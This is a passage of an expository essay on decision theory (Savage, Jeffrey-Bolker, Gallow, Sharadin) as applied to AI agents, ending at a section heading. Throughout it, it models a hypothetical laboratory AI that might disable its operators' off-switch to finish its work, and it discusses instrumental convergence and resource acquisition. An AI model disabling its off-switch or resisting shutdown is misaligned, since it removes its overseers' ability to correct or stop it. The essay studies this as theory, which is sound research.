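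An agent's probabilities can be derived from its preferences between bets. Suppose two acts each give "finished, switch intact" in one column and "off" in the other two. The first gives the better outcome if the operators press before midnight, and the second if they press halfway. An agent that prefers the first act must think a press before midnight more probable than a press halfway, and Savage defines "more probable" by such preferences. If the agent can bet on fine enough events, these comparisons determine numerical probabilities.

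### Sixty-four acts, two of them real

No agent in the laboratory could place those bets. The first requires the agent to finish its work with the switch intact even though the operators pressed the switch before midnight. Savage's agent must still rank this bet, because its preferences cover every function from states to consequences. John Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. With four possible consequences in each of three columns, there are $4^3=64$ acts.

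Four of the 64 are constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. Disabling the switch is one. The other three are being off, half finishing, and finishing with the switch intact, each regardless of what the operators do.

Suppose the agent is certain that an intact switch works and that nothing else can stop the agent. It then considers only two consequences possible in each column, the one from disabling the switch and the one from leaving it alone. That allows $2^3=8$ acts, two of which are its real options. The other six, such as disabling the switch only if the operators are going to press halfway, make sense but would require the agent to know the operators' plans. Each of the remaining 56 acts assigns at least one column a consequence that the agent believes could not happen there.

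Why not drop the 56? Because preferences over the other eight cannot separate beliefs from desires. Compare two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three columns | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Utility of off | 0 | 0.06 |
| Utility of half finished | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Utility of finished, switch intact | 1 | 1.32 |
| Utility of finished, switch disabled | 0.6 | 0.6 |

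Both agents assign an expected utility of 0.65 to leaving the switch alone and 0.6 to disabling it, and they also agree on the expected utilities of the other six acts. Each column contributes only its probability times the gap in utility between its two possible consequences. For a press before midnight, this product is 0.3 × 0.6 for A and 1/3 × 0.54 for B, both of which equal 0.18. The agents do differ on the impossible bets, since A prefers a bet on an early press to a bet on a halfway one, while B is indifferent.

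*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) makes the general point that Savage's proof strategy is not feasible if the set of acts leaves out some of those with finitely many consequences. Even the full ranking yields a unique probability only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the method that produced agent B works on all 64 acts, as *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) explains.

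Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) combined elements of the two theories. Their acts assign a lottery with known chances to each state of nature, a set-up that HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes as simpler than Savage's. The known chances make it possible to measure the agent's probabilities. If the agent is indifferent between a bet on an early press and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the same prize, its probability for an early press is 0.3. Finitely many states are then enough, but the bet on the early press is still one of the 56.

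### Why more detail makes it worse

P3 is plausible only if consequences include everything the agent cares about. If the agent minds working against its operators' wishes, "finished, switch disabled" is worse in the states where they try to stop it than in the state where they don't. To restore P3, the modeller has to split that consequence into "finished against the operators' wishes" and "finished with nobody objecting". But the rectangular field then contains an act that yields "finished against the operators' wishes" in the state where the operators have no objection. This is a contradiction, whereas an intact switch that fails would only require a miracle.

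The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework, because the demand to rank every function becomes less plausible as the consequences become more detailed. The repair to Allais's example has the same problem, since a consequence such as "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" makes no sense as the result of an act in a choice that offers no sure thing. An encyclopedia article, *Savage, Leonard James*, points out that constant acts also prevent the theory from treating risk as a consequence, because an act with the same result in every state involves no risk.

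This is awkward for arguments about AI, because people hope to build agents that care about obeying their operators or about not gambling with the operators' safety. Such an agent's preferences depend on the relation between what it does and what state it is in, and Savage's theory can accommodate them only by adding acts that make no sense.

### An agent that is part of its world

Recent work on agents that are part of the world they reason about criticizes Savage's framework for failing two requirements, which *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls richness and austerity. Richness requires a model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. Savage's framework violates richness because "I will disable the switch" is not an event, so the agent has no degree of belief in it. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever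 the agent is certain cannot happen. The 56 acts violate austerity because they include some that the agent is certain cannot happen.

One answer to the second complaint is that the extra acts are a harmless idealisation. Savage's agent already has unlimited powers of deduction, which no real agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Dreier as arguing that nonsensical acts are not such an important problem. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) accept unlimited deduction but object to an agent that has to treat impossible fantasies as if they were real. In an example of Savage's, a man is deciding whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to an omelet. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. The man can imagine this, but he also has to take it seriously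 enough to rank it alongside his real options.

Gaifman and Liu prove that most of this is unnecessary. For acts with finitely many consequences, two constant acts are enough, provided the agent is not indifferent between them. The theorem then assigns utilities to every consequence that some act could bring about. In the laboratory example, suppose the agent can also shut itself down. "Off" then becomes possible in every column, as "finished, switch disabled" already was, so the agent can consider bets that yield one or the other without imagining anything impossible. Such bets distinguish A from B. The agent must still rank acts pieced together from parts of other acts, including those that would require knowing the operators' plans in advance, but these acts describe something that could happen.

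The complaint also has less force against an agent that already has explicit probabilities and utilities, because it can rank all 64 acts by arithmetic. Results about random agents start from utilities, so they don't rely on Savage's proof, and they carry over to his tables. Convergence depends on whether the utilities of the consequences or the ranking of the acts is random. In the earlier version with two jobs, disabling the switch is still best with probability 0.585 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The first figure is higher because the two acts that leave the switch alone, one for each job, share a 30 per cent chance of the agent being off. Their expected utilities therefore vary less and move together, so one of them is less often the best act.

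Another answer to the first complaint, about the agent's beliefs concerning itself, is that an agent needs no probabilities for its own acts while it is choosing. Savage's formula contains none. They would also be hard to measure. An agent that bets on leaving the switch alone can win by leaving it alone, so its bets would reveal what it wants to do rather than what it expects to do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to such probabilities, and Levi holds that they have no sensible interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that the probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

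Spohn and Levi's position seems defensible for a single immediate choice, but much less so for an agent that has to predict what it will do tomorrow, or whose operators have been testing copies of it. A reader commenting on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggests that we can make Savage's framework as rich as we like by stretching the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". For instance, we could let the states describe the agent's own dispositions. But what the agent does would then be evidence about which state it is in, which makes it harder to maintain the assumption that states do not depend on acts.

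### Building the table from a language

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that most interesting decisions do not come with a given set of states and outcomes. In their theory, the agent ranks simple programs of the form "if this test holds, do $a$, otherwise do $b$". They prove that if the ranking satisfies suitable axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent maximises expected utility. An observer could therefore test whether an agent maximises expected utility without first knowing which states and outcomes it distinguishes.

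In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) use language to describe the effects of acts as well as the tests. The basic acts have the form $do(\varphi)$, meaning that the agent makes the sentence $\varphi$ true. Such an act is underspecified. For example, making it true that the minimum wage is $15 leaves open whether businesses close. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore add a selection function, which philosophers use to interpret statements about what would have happened. For each state and each $\varphi$, it picks the state the agent considers "closest" among those where $\varphi$ is true. Two policymakers with the same values and the same beliefs about the present can still disagree about raising the minimum wage, because they can differ on which state with a $15 minimum wage is closest.

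We can infer the agent's selection function from its preferences. Suppose a language has two basic sentences, "the switch is disabled" and "the operators know", both currently false. The act $do(\text{disabled})$ doesn't specify whether the operators find out. If the agent is indifferent between $do(\text{disabled})$ and $do(\text{disabled and they know})$, but not between $do(\text{disabled})$ and $do(\text{disabled and they don't know})$, then it assumes that disabling the switch would alert them.

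The main axiom is cancellation. Let $(a,b)$ stand for "if the test holds, do $a$, otherwise do $b$". If the test holds, the pair $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ gives $a$ and $c$, and so does the pair $(a,d)$ and $(c,b)$. If the test fails, both pairs give $b$ and $d$. The two pairs are therefore equally good overall, so an agent that finds $(a,b)$ at least as good as $(a,d)$ must find $(c,b)$ at least as good as $(c,d)$, which is the sure-thing principle. The full axiom extends this reasoning to lists of any length. Three further axioms govern the selection function. Under the first, making something true when it is already true counts as doing nothing. Under the second, an ambiguous act in a fully described situation is as good as one of its precise versions. Under the third, closeness is transitive.

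Bjorndahl and Halpern use these axioms to construct a single set that serves as both states and outcomes. Each member is a pair of complete descriptions, one of how things are and one of how they were before the act. The earlier description is needed because the first stage of the proof yields only a value for performing a given act in a given situation, and that value is the product of a probability and a utility. To separate the two, they choose any probabilities that give every description some weight and divide the value by them. Agents A and B differed in just this way. The theorem therefore shows that the agent acts as if it had some beliefs and desires, but not which ones.

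The theory also doesn't fully meet the demand for austerity. The agent must rank $do(\varphi)$ for every complete description, so an agent certain that its operators would notice it disabling the switch must still rank disabling it without their knowing. It doesn't have to rank outright contradictions, though, because outcomes are states. Finishing "against the operators' wishes" when they have no objection just means moving to a state in which they object. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2023) later extended the theory to acts performed one after another, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody answers. Its theorem requires only a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies a version of cancellation, and it works for any finite set of basic acts. A basic act still succeeds in every state, so an agent that might try to disable the switch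 and fail needs a separate description for trying.

The modeller now chooses the vocabulary instead of the table, but has less freedom in that choice. For instance, a language that can express $do(\text{disabled})$ cannot produce the coarse description of the laboratory, because the act always leads to a state in which "the switch is disabled" is true.

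## Preferences over propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory replaces Savage's table with a single ranking of propositions, which includes acts, events and consequences. We can think of a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, so "A or B" covers every world in either set and "A and B" covers only the worlds in both. Jeffrey uses "desirability" to mean how much the agent wants a proposition to be true. It plays the same role as utility in other theories.

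### The desirability of disabling the switch

Suppose a proposition $A$ can be true in several ways, $A_1,\dots,A_n$, no two of which can hold together. Its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each is given $A$:

$$Des(A)=\sum_i P(A_i\mid A)\,Des(A_i)$$

The second agent in the opening example assigned a utility of 0.6 to the outcome of cataloguing with the switch disabled. Jeffrey's formula lets us break that number down. Perhaps the agent gives 0.75 to cataloguing with the switch disabled if nobody presses the switch, and 0.25 if the operators do. If the chance of a press is 30 per cent, "I disable the switch" has a desirability of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6.

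Now suppose that tampering alarms the operators, so that a press is 50 per cent likely given that the agent disables the switch and still 30 per cent likely given that it doesn't. The desirability of disabling the switch falls to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5. Leaving it alone still has a desirability of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent does that. Savage's theory would have required a new table. In Jeffrey's theory, "I disable the switch and the operators press it" is an ordinary conjunction to which the agent gives a positive probability.

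We could break down the 0.25 further, since operators might press on purpose or by accident. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes this point with one of Savage's own consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely it is to end in drowning. In Jeffrey's theory every value depends on beliefs in this way, so there is no separate class of outcomes and no difference between desirability and expected desirability.

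The agent also has probabilities for its own acts. If it thinks it is 20 per cent likely to disable the switch, then "I disable the switch or leave it alone" has a desirability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. Changing the 20 per cent would change the 0.66 but not the 0.5 or the 0.7, so the agent's forecast of its own choice doesn't affect which option scores higher. It is still an odd way to deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the agent seems to assess its options from a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness in a model of the agent's own point of view. (The formula, applied to acts, gives the evidential rule, but a causal decision theorist can keep the propositions and use a different rule.)

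### Averaging, impartiality and Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey's theory has its own representation theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s. The theorem requires the agent's ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy two further axioms.

Averaging applies to propositions A and B that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between A and B, it ranks "A or B" level with both. The 0.66 above lies between 0.5 and 0.7, as averaging requires. Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, whereas Jeffrey's agent evaluates "A or B" using the probabilities it already assigns to A and B. Allais's ticket-holders violate independence but do not directly violate averaging.

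Impartiality is harder to motivate. It rests on a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Let C be a proposition incompatible with both, with a desirability of 1 and a probability of 0.1. Then "A or C" has a desirability of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, while "B or C" has 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, because B is less probable than A and so lowers the average less. The agent would be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" only if A and B were equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to have the same result whichever C we use, provided C's desirability differs from that of A and B.

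Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome complains that the axiom can be explained only by assuming the weighted average that the theorem is supposed to establish, but adds that Savage's P4 has exactly the same problem.

Bolker's theorem says that if the ranking meets these conditions, there are two measures, $P$ and $\nu$, such that

$$A\succeq B\iff \frac{\nu(A)}{P(A)}\ \ge\ \frac{\nu(B)}{P(B)}$$

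$P$ is a probability measure. The other measure, $\nu$, can be negative. It is a proposition's desirability multiplied by its probability, so desirability is the ratio $\nu/P$. Both measures add up across incompatible propositions, and dividing the total for $\nu$ by the total for $P$ gives Jeffrey's formula. The theorem also requires the propositions to form a complete atomless algebra, which means, among other things, that the agent can always divide a proposition further.

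Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a set of notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, distinguishes what the averaging and impartiality axioms each contribute. Averaging alone provides, for each level of desirability $x$, a measure that is negative for propositions better than $x$, positive for worse ones and zero for those exactly at $x$. Impartiality is equivalent to the claim that all these measures have the form $x\,P(A)-\nu(A)$. It therefore adds a single probability measure, $P$, that applies at every level of desirability.

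### One ranking, several sets of beliefs

The measures $P$ and $\nu$ in the theorem need not be unique. Let A be "the laboratory's grant is renewed" and B "the grant is not renewed". We could describe an agent as giving each a probability of 0.5, with a desirability of 1 for A and −1 for B. We could equally give A a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and B a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. On both descriptions the agent prefers A to B, and "A or B", which is certain, has a desirability of 0.

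These descriptions also agree about all the finer propositions, whereas agreement about only three would be easy to arrange. The table adds a third description and a fair coin that the agent doesn't care about.

| Proposition | First description | Second description | Third description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | probability 0.5, desirability 1 | 0.75, 2/3 | 0.25, 2 |
| A or B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
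| B, or A with heads | 0.75, −1/3 | 0.625, −2/5 | 0.875, −2/7 |
| B | 0.5, −1 | 0.25, −2 | 0.75, −2/3 |

The second description adds half of $\nu$ to each probability and leaves $\nu$ unchanged. A proposition with desirability $u$ on the first description therefore has desirability $u/(1+u/2)$ on the second. This value increases with $u$ over the relevant range, so the order of the propositions stays the same. The third description subtracts half of $\nu$ instead. The same preferences therefore fit both an agent that thinks renewal is likely and fairly good and an agent that thinks it is unlikely and wonderful.

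Bolker also proved exactly how far this freedom extends. New measures $\nu'$ and $P'$ represent the same preferences as the old ones if and only if

$$\nu'=a\,\nu+b\,P,\qquad P'=c\,\nu+d\,P$$

for numbers that meet three conditions: $ad-bc>0$, which preserves the order; $c\,\nu(T)+d=1$, where $T$ is the proposition that is certain, so that $T$ keeps a probability of 1; and $c\,\nu(A)+d\,P(A)>0$ for every $A$ in the ranking, so that no probability is zero or negative. Desirability then becomes

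$$Des'=\frac{a\,Des+b}{c\,Des+d}$$

The second description has $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1/2$ and $d=1$. Setting $c=0$ keeps the probabilities fixed and leaves the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit.

An agent's preferences between propositions also don't determine its beliefs about how its acts relate to the world, including whether it regards its own choice as evidence. Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, treats $P$ and $\nu$ as the two coordinates of a point, so changing the description can mean rotating the axes. In one example, an agent chooses between a left path and a right path and is in one of two equally probable worlds. In Left World the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1, while in Right World the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. On the original description, the choice of path is no evidence about which world the agent is in. After a rotation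 of 30 degrees the agent still prefers to go left, but the probability of Left World is now about 25 per cent given that it goes left and 69 per cent given that it goes right.

Preferences determine probabilities less tightly here because we don't ask the agent to rank impossible bets. In the discussion of Savage, the two agents differed only in how they ranked such bets. Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey give much the same explanation. In their view, rival theories determine probabilities more tightly because they start from preferences over gambles, many of which nothing in the world could bring about.

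The probabilities become unique if some propositions are as desirable as you like and others as undesirable as you like, because any nonzero $c$ then makes $c\,Des+d$ negative somewhere, which the third condition forbids. Such preferences have no best or worst proposition, but Broome finds it unclear what else they would be like, and some preferences with no best or worst proposition don't meet the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other ways to get uniqueness. James Joyce adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable, and Richard Bradley adds conditional propositions, such as "if the operators press, the agent stops", to the ranking.

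Joyce does not regard the original result as a failure, because he sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preference should be enough to fix a person's beliefs. That seems right as a claim about rationality. But the result is still a problem for an engineer who hopes to infer an AI agent's beliefs from its choices, and it complicates any attempt to draw an agent's utilities at random.

### An agent with beliefs about itself

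Jeffrey's framework meets the requirements of richness and austerity that Savage's fails, so *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a 2025 post by Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, recommends it for agents that are part of the world they reason about. The framework is rich enough to treat "I will disable the switch" and "by midnight I will be 90 per cent sure that the operators are asleep" as propositions like any other. Its axioms also meet the austerity requirement by keeping impossible propositions out of the ranking. Averaging puts "A or B" strictly between A and B whenever the agent prefers one to the other, but if B had a probability of zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A.

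The framework requires an agent to have probabilities for acts that it is still considering. Spohn and Levi reject such probabilities, but Elliott's *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* argues that they are possible. Elliott also thinks that leaving them out creates serious difficulties for anyone who uses Savage-style theorems to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

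Once an austere agent becomes certain that it will leave the switch alone, "I disable the switch" has probability zero and drops out of the ranking, so the agent can no longer compare its two options. In the comments on the subjective naturalism post, readers worry more generally that an austere agent cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. The reply there is that much useful counterfactual reasoning is really about the future. An agent that asks how things would have gone had it disabled the switch may be working out what to do on similar nights. This is a fair answer for decisions that will recur, but it offers little to an agent that faces a choice only once.

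Another remedy is never to let the agent become certain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a learning agent that predicts a universe containing both its actions and its observations, and plans by conditioning on those actions. Its definitions include a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history positive probability. Such an agent can always compare its options, but only because it never rules out doing something it regards as foolish.

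### Doing without complete worlds

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) gives a different reason for starting from propositions. It argues against the view that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a number to every possible physical configuration of the universe. No agent could describe a whole universe, let alone score it, and in Jeffrey's framework it doesn't need to. A world would be a proposition that settles every question, but the theory doesn't require such propositions to exist, and Bolker's axioms exclude them. The agent evaluates "the samples get catalogued" directly, without first adding up the values of all the arrangements of particles in which that is true.

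Demski illustrates the difference with a button. The agent gets 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does, and it may push on any day it likes. We can write a complete history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and 0 for every other day. A program that scores histories would search for the 1, and on the string of endless 0s it would search for ever. No program can compute this utility function, yet an agent can still have sensible expectations about it. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push, 1/4 that it will push on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The desirability of its situation is then 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and the desirability to about −3.3, and after two days they are 1/5 and −6. (An agent that noticed this would push the button at once.)

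In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy finds the case for Jeffrey's framework weak. One objection concerns computability. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the button gets pushed on day $n$ exactly if the program halts after $n$ steps. An agent can compute the probability of any sequence of pushes and non-pushes over finitely many days. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. So taking expectations as basic does not guarantee that the agent can compute them. Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

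The other objection is about changing concepts. An agent that cares about samples, or human welfare, needs some way to keep caring about them when it adopts a new theory of what the world is made of. Kosoy agrees that this is a problem for utility functions over physical configurations, but argues that Jeffrey's framework isn't enough to solve it, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent frames its propositions, or how desirabilities should change as the agent learns. Kosoy also argues that the framework isn't necessary, because another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem while keeping a utility function. That theory replaces ordinary expectations with a generalised kind and has its own caveats.

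Demski later conceded that the post had conflated several points and set up a false dichotomy for illustration. The more modest claim that an agent can have coherent preferences without evaluating complete worlds survives Kosoy's criticism. This matters for results that count worlds, because counting them requires a list of worlds that such an agent doesn't have.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) supplies part of what Kosoy asked for. It uses Jeffrey's framework to model an agent that splits a coarse option into finer ones. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that "divide the orange" could mean giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind, which suits both. The paper assumes that an agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have, on average, after thinking more.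 Suppose an agent values an option at 0.7 and expects to find that it comes in two equally probable versions, worth 0.9 and 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the agent can then choose the better version, so it expects to gain 0.2 by thinking first.

London and Mohseni's assumption constrains what an agent may expect of its future values, but it doesn't determine what those values should be when the agent acquires a wholly new concept. They also suspect that similar results hold in the frameworks of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If so, Jeffrey's framework is convenient for this purpose but not necessary, much as Kosoy argued.

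### What it takes to promote a goal

A goal in this framework is a proposition that the agent wants to be true. But an agent can want a proposition to be true just because it would be good news. It might prefer "the operators are asleep" to its negation only because sleeping operators don't press switches. The simplest way to model a final goal $G$ is to give a desirability of 1 to every way in which $G$ could be true and 0 to every way in which it could be false. For such an agent, Jeffrey's formula reduces to

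$$Des(A)=P(G\mid A)$$

so the desirability of an act is just the probability of the goal given the act.

Bostrom's thesis seems to need something similar, since he claims that certain means would increase the chances of achieving almost any goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024) argues that the thesis is incomplete until we say what it is for an act to promote a goal. Sharadin reconstructs the argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Therefore almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and disputes the second.

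On the probability-raising account, an act promotes a goal if the goal is more probable given the act than it is at some baseline, but it is hard to say what the baseline should be. Suppose the laboratory agent's only goal is to get the samples catalogued, and it has a third option, which is to leave the switch intact but ask the operators to postpone any shutdown until morning. The probability of success is 1 if it disables the switch, 0.9 if it asks, and 0.7 if it does nothing. Asking seems to be a good way to promote the goal.

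Suppose the baseline is the probability of success before the agent acts. If the agent is 80 per cent likely to disable the switch, 10 per cent likely to ask and 10 per cent likely to do nothing, the baseline is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.96. Asking lowers the probability to 0.9, so it counts as working against the goal. If the agent were instead 80 per cent likely to do nothing and 10 per cent likely to take each of the other options, the baseline would be 0.75 and asking would count as promoting the goal. The two cases differ only in the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, and asking is equally good for the samples in both.

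Using the probability of success given that the agent doesn't ask yields the same two answers, because the overall probability always lies between that probability and the probability given asking. Using the probability given that the agent does nothing gets this case right but implies that doing nothing can never promote a goal. Sharadin's counterexample is a job applicant who is sure to be hired unless he follows up his application.

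Sharadin favours the solution in Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, on which an act promotes the satisfaction of a desire only in contrast with some other act. Asking promotes the goal in contrast with doing nothing, but not in contrast with disabling the switch. For an agent with one all-or-nothing goal, these contrasts are comparisons of desirability, so we can make them in Jeffrey's framework without a baseline.

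Sharadin then asks what alternative resource-gathering is being compared with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that is worrying only if agents often have to choose between those two options. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be worrying in many situations, but it doesn't promote almost any goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class is less likely to achieve that with a million. Defining promotion by how closely the world fits the content of the goal doesn't help either. Counting another grain of sand brings the world closer to one in which all the grains have been counted, but owning more resources does not, unless the goal includes owning them.

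Open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, are harder for Sharadin's argument to handle. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that pursuing vast resources, unlike having them, is difficult and can fail disastrously. The first reply is strong against a claim about almost all goals. But the gum example depends on the two probabilities being exactly equal, and an agent that is never quite sure it has succeeded might always raise the probability slightly by checking again with better instruments. Whether that would justify a large and risky acquisition depends on the downsides and on what else the agent wants. Sharadin's main argument doesn't address how strong such reasons are, though he expects them to be weak.

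The contrastive account is less reassuring about the off-switch case. The alternative to disabling the switch is leaving it alone, which is safe, and disabling it raises the probability of success from 0.7 to 1 for any goal that the agent will certainly achieve if it is running at midnight and cannot achieve otherwise. So the claim about promotion is true of many goals, and it is worrying. But it doesn't settle what an agent with other concerns would do, such as the second agent in the opening example, which leaves the switch alone.

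## When the description of the world includes the act

An agent can prefer leaving its off-switch alone as an end in itself only if the worlds it compares include what it did. Including acts can considerably change the results about random agents. In the lamp example, adding actions to the observation histories raised the probability of ending influence from 1/5 to 1/2. Gallow studies the effect in general, starting with a single-choice model simple enough to check line by line.

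### Two meanings of "small world"

Gallow calls a decision a small-world decision if some world could result from two different acts, and a grand-world decision if no world could. The coarse description of the laboratory gives a small-world decision, because the samples could be catalogued whether the agent disables the switch or leaves it alone. If the outcomes include the condition of the switch, no outcome could result from both acts, so the decision is a grand-world one.

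Gallow admits to slightly abusing Savage's terms. For Savage, a small world is a description that leaves out distinctions a full description would contain. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, follows Savage's usage in defending probabilistic theories against critics who fault them for failing on "grand-world" problems.

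The same model can be grand in one sense and small in the other. A model that tracks every atom in the laboratory but not the agent's choice could be vast by Savage's standard, yet give a small-world decision by Gallow's. A model with just two worlds, "I disabled the switch" and "I left it alone", is tiny by Savage's standard but grand by Gallow's. A decision with Savage's full set of acts is always small-world in Gallow's sense, because many of those acts could lead to the same consequence. From here on, "small-world" and "grand-world" have Gallow's meaning.

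### The model and its five propositions

The model has finitely many worlds. A desire function $D$ assigns each world a number, and a higher number means the world better satisfies the agent's desires. The agent maximises expected utility as defined earlier, with $D(W)$ in place of $u(W)$, and $P_A(W)$ can have either the evidential or the causal reading.

Gallow then draws the numbers $D(W)$ at random under the three conditions introduced earlier. The numbers are independent, share a mean $\mu$, and are each distributed symmetrically about it. A fourth condition is that each $D(W)$ has a probability density, which rules out ties between acts that give the worlds different probabilities.

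Independent draws from one bell curve satisfy all four, as do independent uniform draws. The distributions need not have the same shape, so the value of one world might vary widely while another's hardly varies. Tarsney's permutation symmetry requires every outcome to have the same distribution, but permits lopsided distributions and dependence between outcomes. He avoids assuming independence because ignorance about an agent's goals does not clearly justify it.

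| Proposition | Claim | Assumption about desires | Needs a grand world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If two acts give the worlds different probabilities, infinitely many desire functions favour each over the other | None | No |
| 2 | For any act, infinitely many desire functions make it better than every alternative | None | Yes |
| 3 | Of two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one | The four conditions | No |
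| 4 | An act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance | The four conditions, with the same bell curve for every world | Yes |
| 5 | Each of $n$ acts is best with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$ | The four conditions | Yes |

### An act that nobody could strictly prefer

The proof of Proposition 1 uses a set of worlds that is more probable given $A$ than given $B$. Any desire function that gives one number to the worlds in the set and a smaller number to all the others favours $A$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the other half of the result.

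It is harder for an act to beat all its rivals at once, as Gallow shows with a decision called Certain and Uncertain Acts. For each world, the agent has an act that is sure to bring it about. The agent also has an uncertain act that might lead to any of the worlds. The expected utility of the uncertain act is a weighted average of the worlds' values, which can't exceed the largest of them, so some certain act is always at least as good. The uncertain act ties for best only if the agent values every world equally.

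The laboratory has this structure if cataloguing is the only job and the agent can also shut itself down. Disabling the switch guarantees "catalogued", shutting down guarantees "off", and leaving the switch alone gives a 70 per cent chance of "catalogued" and a 30 per cent chance of "off". On this small-world description, no possible agent strictly prefers to leave the switch alone, because an agent that prefers "catalogued" does better by disabling the switch and an agent that prefers "off" does better by shutting itself down.

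A grand-world description has four worlds instead of two, because it distinguishes being shut down by the operators from shutting oneself down, and working with the switch intact from working with it disabled. An agent might now like working with its operators' permission so much that leaving the switch alone is its best option. Proposition 2 guarantees that, for every act in a grand-world decision, some desires make that act the best option. The proof assigns a number $x$ to every world where the agent does $A$ and a smaller number $y$ to the rest, so $A$ has an expected utility of $x$ and every other act has $y$. Caring only about doing $A$ is a strange goal, but less extreme ones also work. Gallow's example is an agent that prefers not to know the future, and so chooses the uncertain act.

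### Any two acts are evenly matched

We can prove Proposition 3 by reflection. Replacing every value $\mu+x$ with $\mu-x$ reverses the order of any two acts' expected utilities. Since the values are independent and each is distributed symmetrically about $\mu$, the reflected desires are as probable as the originals. So $A$ and $B$ are equally likely to beat each other.

With one job and no option of shutting itself down, the agent therefore disables the switch with probability 1/2. This holds however likely the switch is to be pressed, and whether or not the description of each world includes the switch's condition. It also follows that no act in a one-off decision has a probability above 1/2 of being the unique best, since it would have to beat every rival.

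The reflection argument allows the utilities to be correlated, but their joint distribution must be symmetric, meaning that reflecting all of them together about the mean leaves it unchanged. Suppose the three outcomes are "off", "catalogued, switch disabled" and "catalogued, switch intact". One of them is worth 1 to the agent, the others are worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. Disabling the switch is then best with probability 1/3, because leaving it alone gives some chance of either of the other outcomes. If one outcome is worth 0 and the other two are worth 1, the probability rises to 2/3.

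Both distributions satisfy permutation symmetry. Tarsney calls agents of the first kind "hard to please" and agents of the second kind "easy to please", and uses similar cases to show that a random agent's choices can depend on the shape of the distribution. (Neither distribution meets his condition that no utility function can be ruled out, but distributions that do meet it can come arbitrarily close.) Proposition 3 therefore depends both on our not knowing which outcomes an agent prefers and on the assumption that goals are no more likely to be hard to satisfy than easy. That assumption is doubtful for a goal such as curing a disease, since most ways things could go leave the disease uncured.

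### The bias towards leaving less to chance

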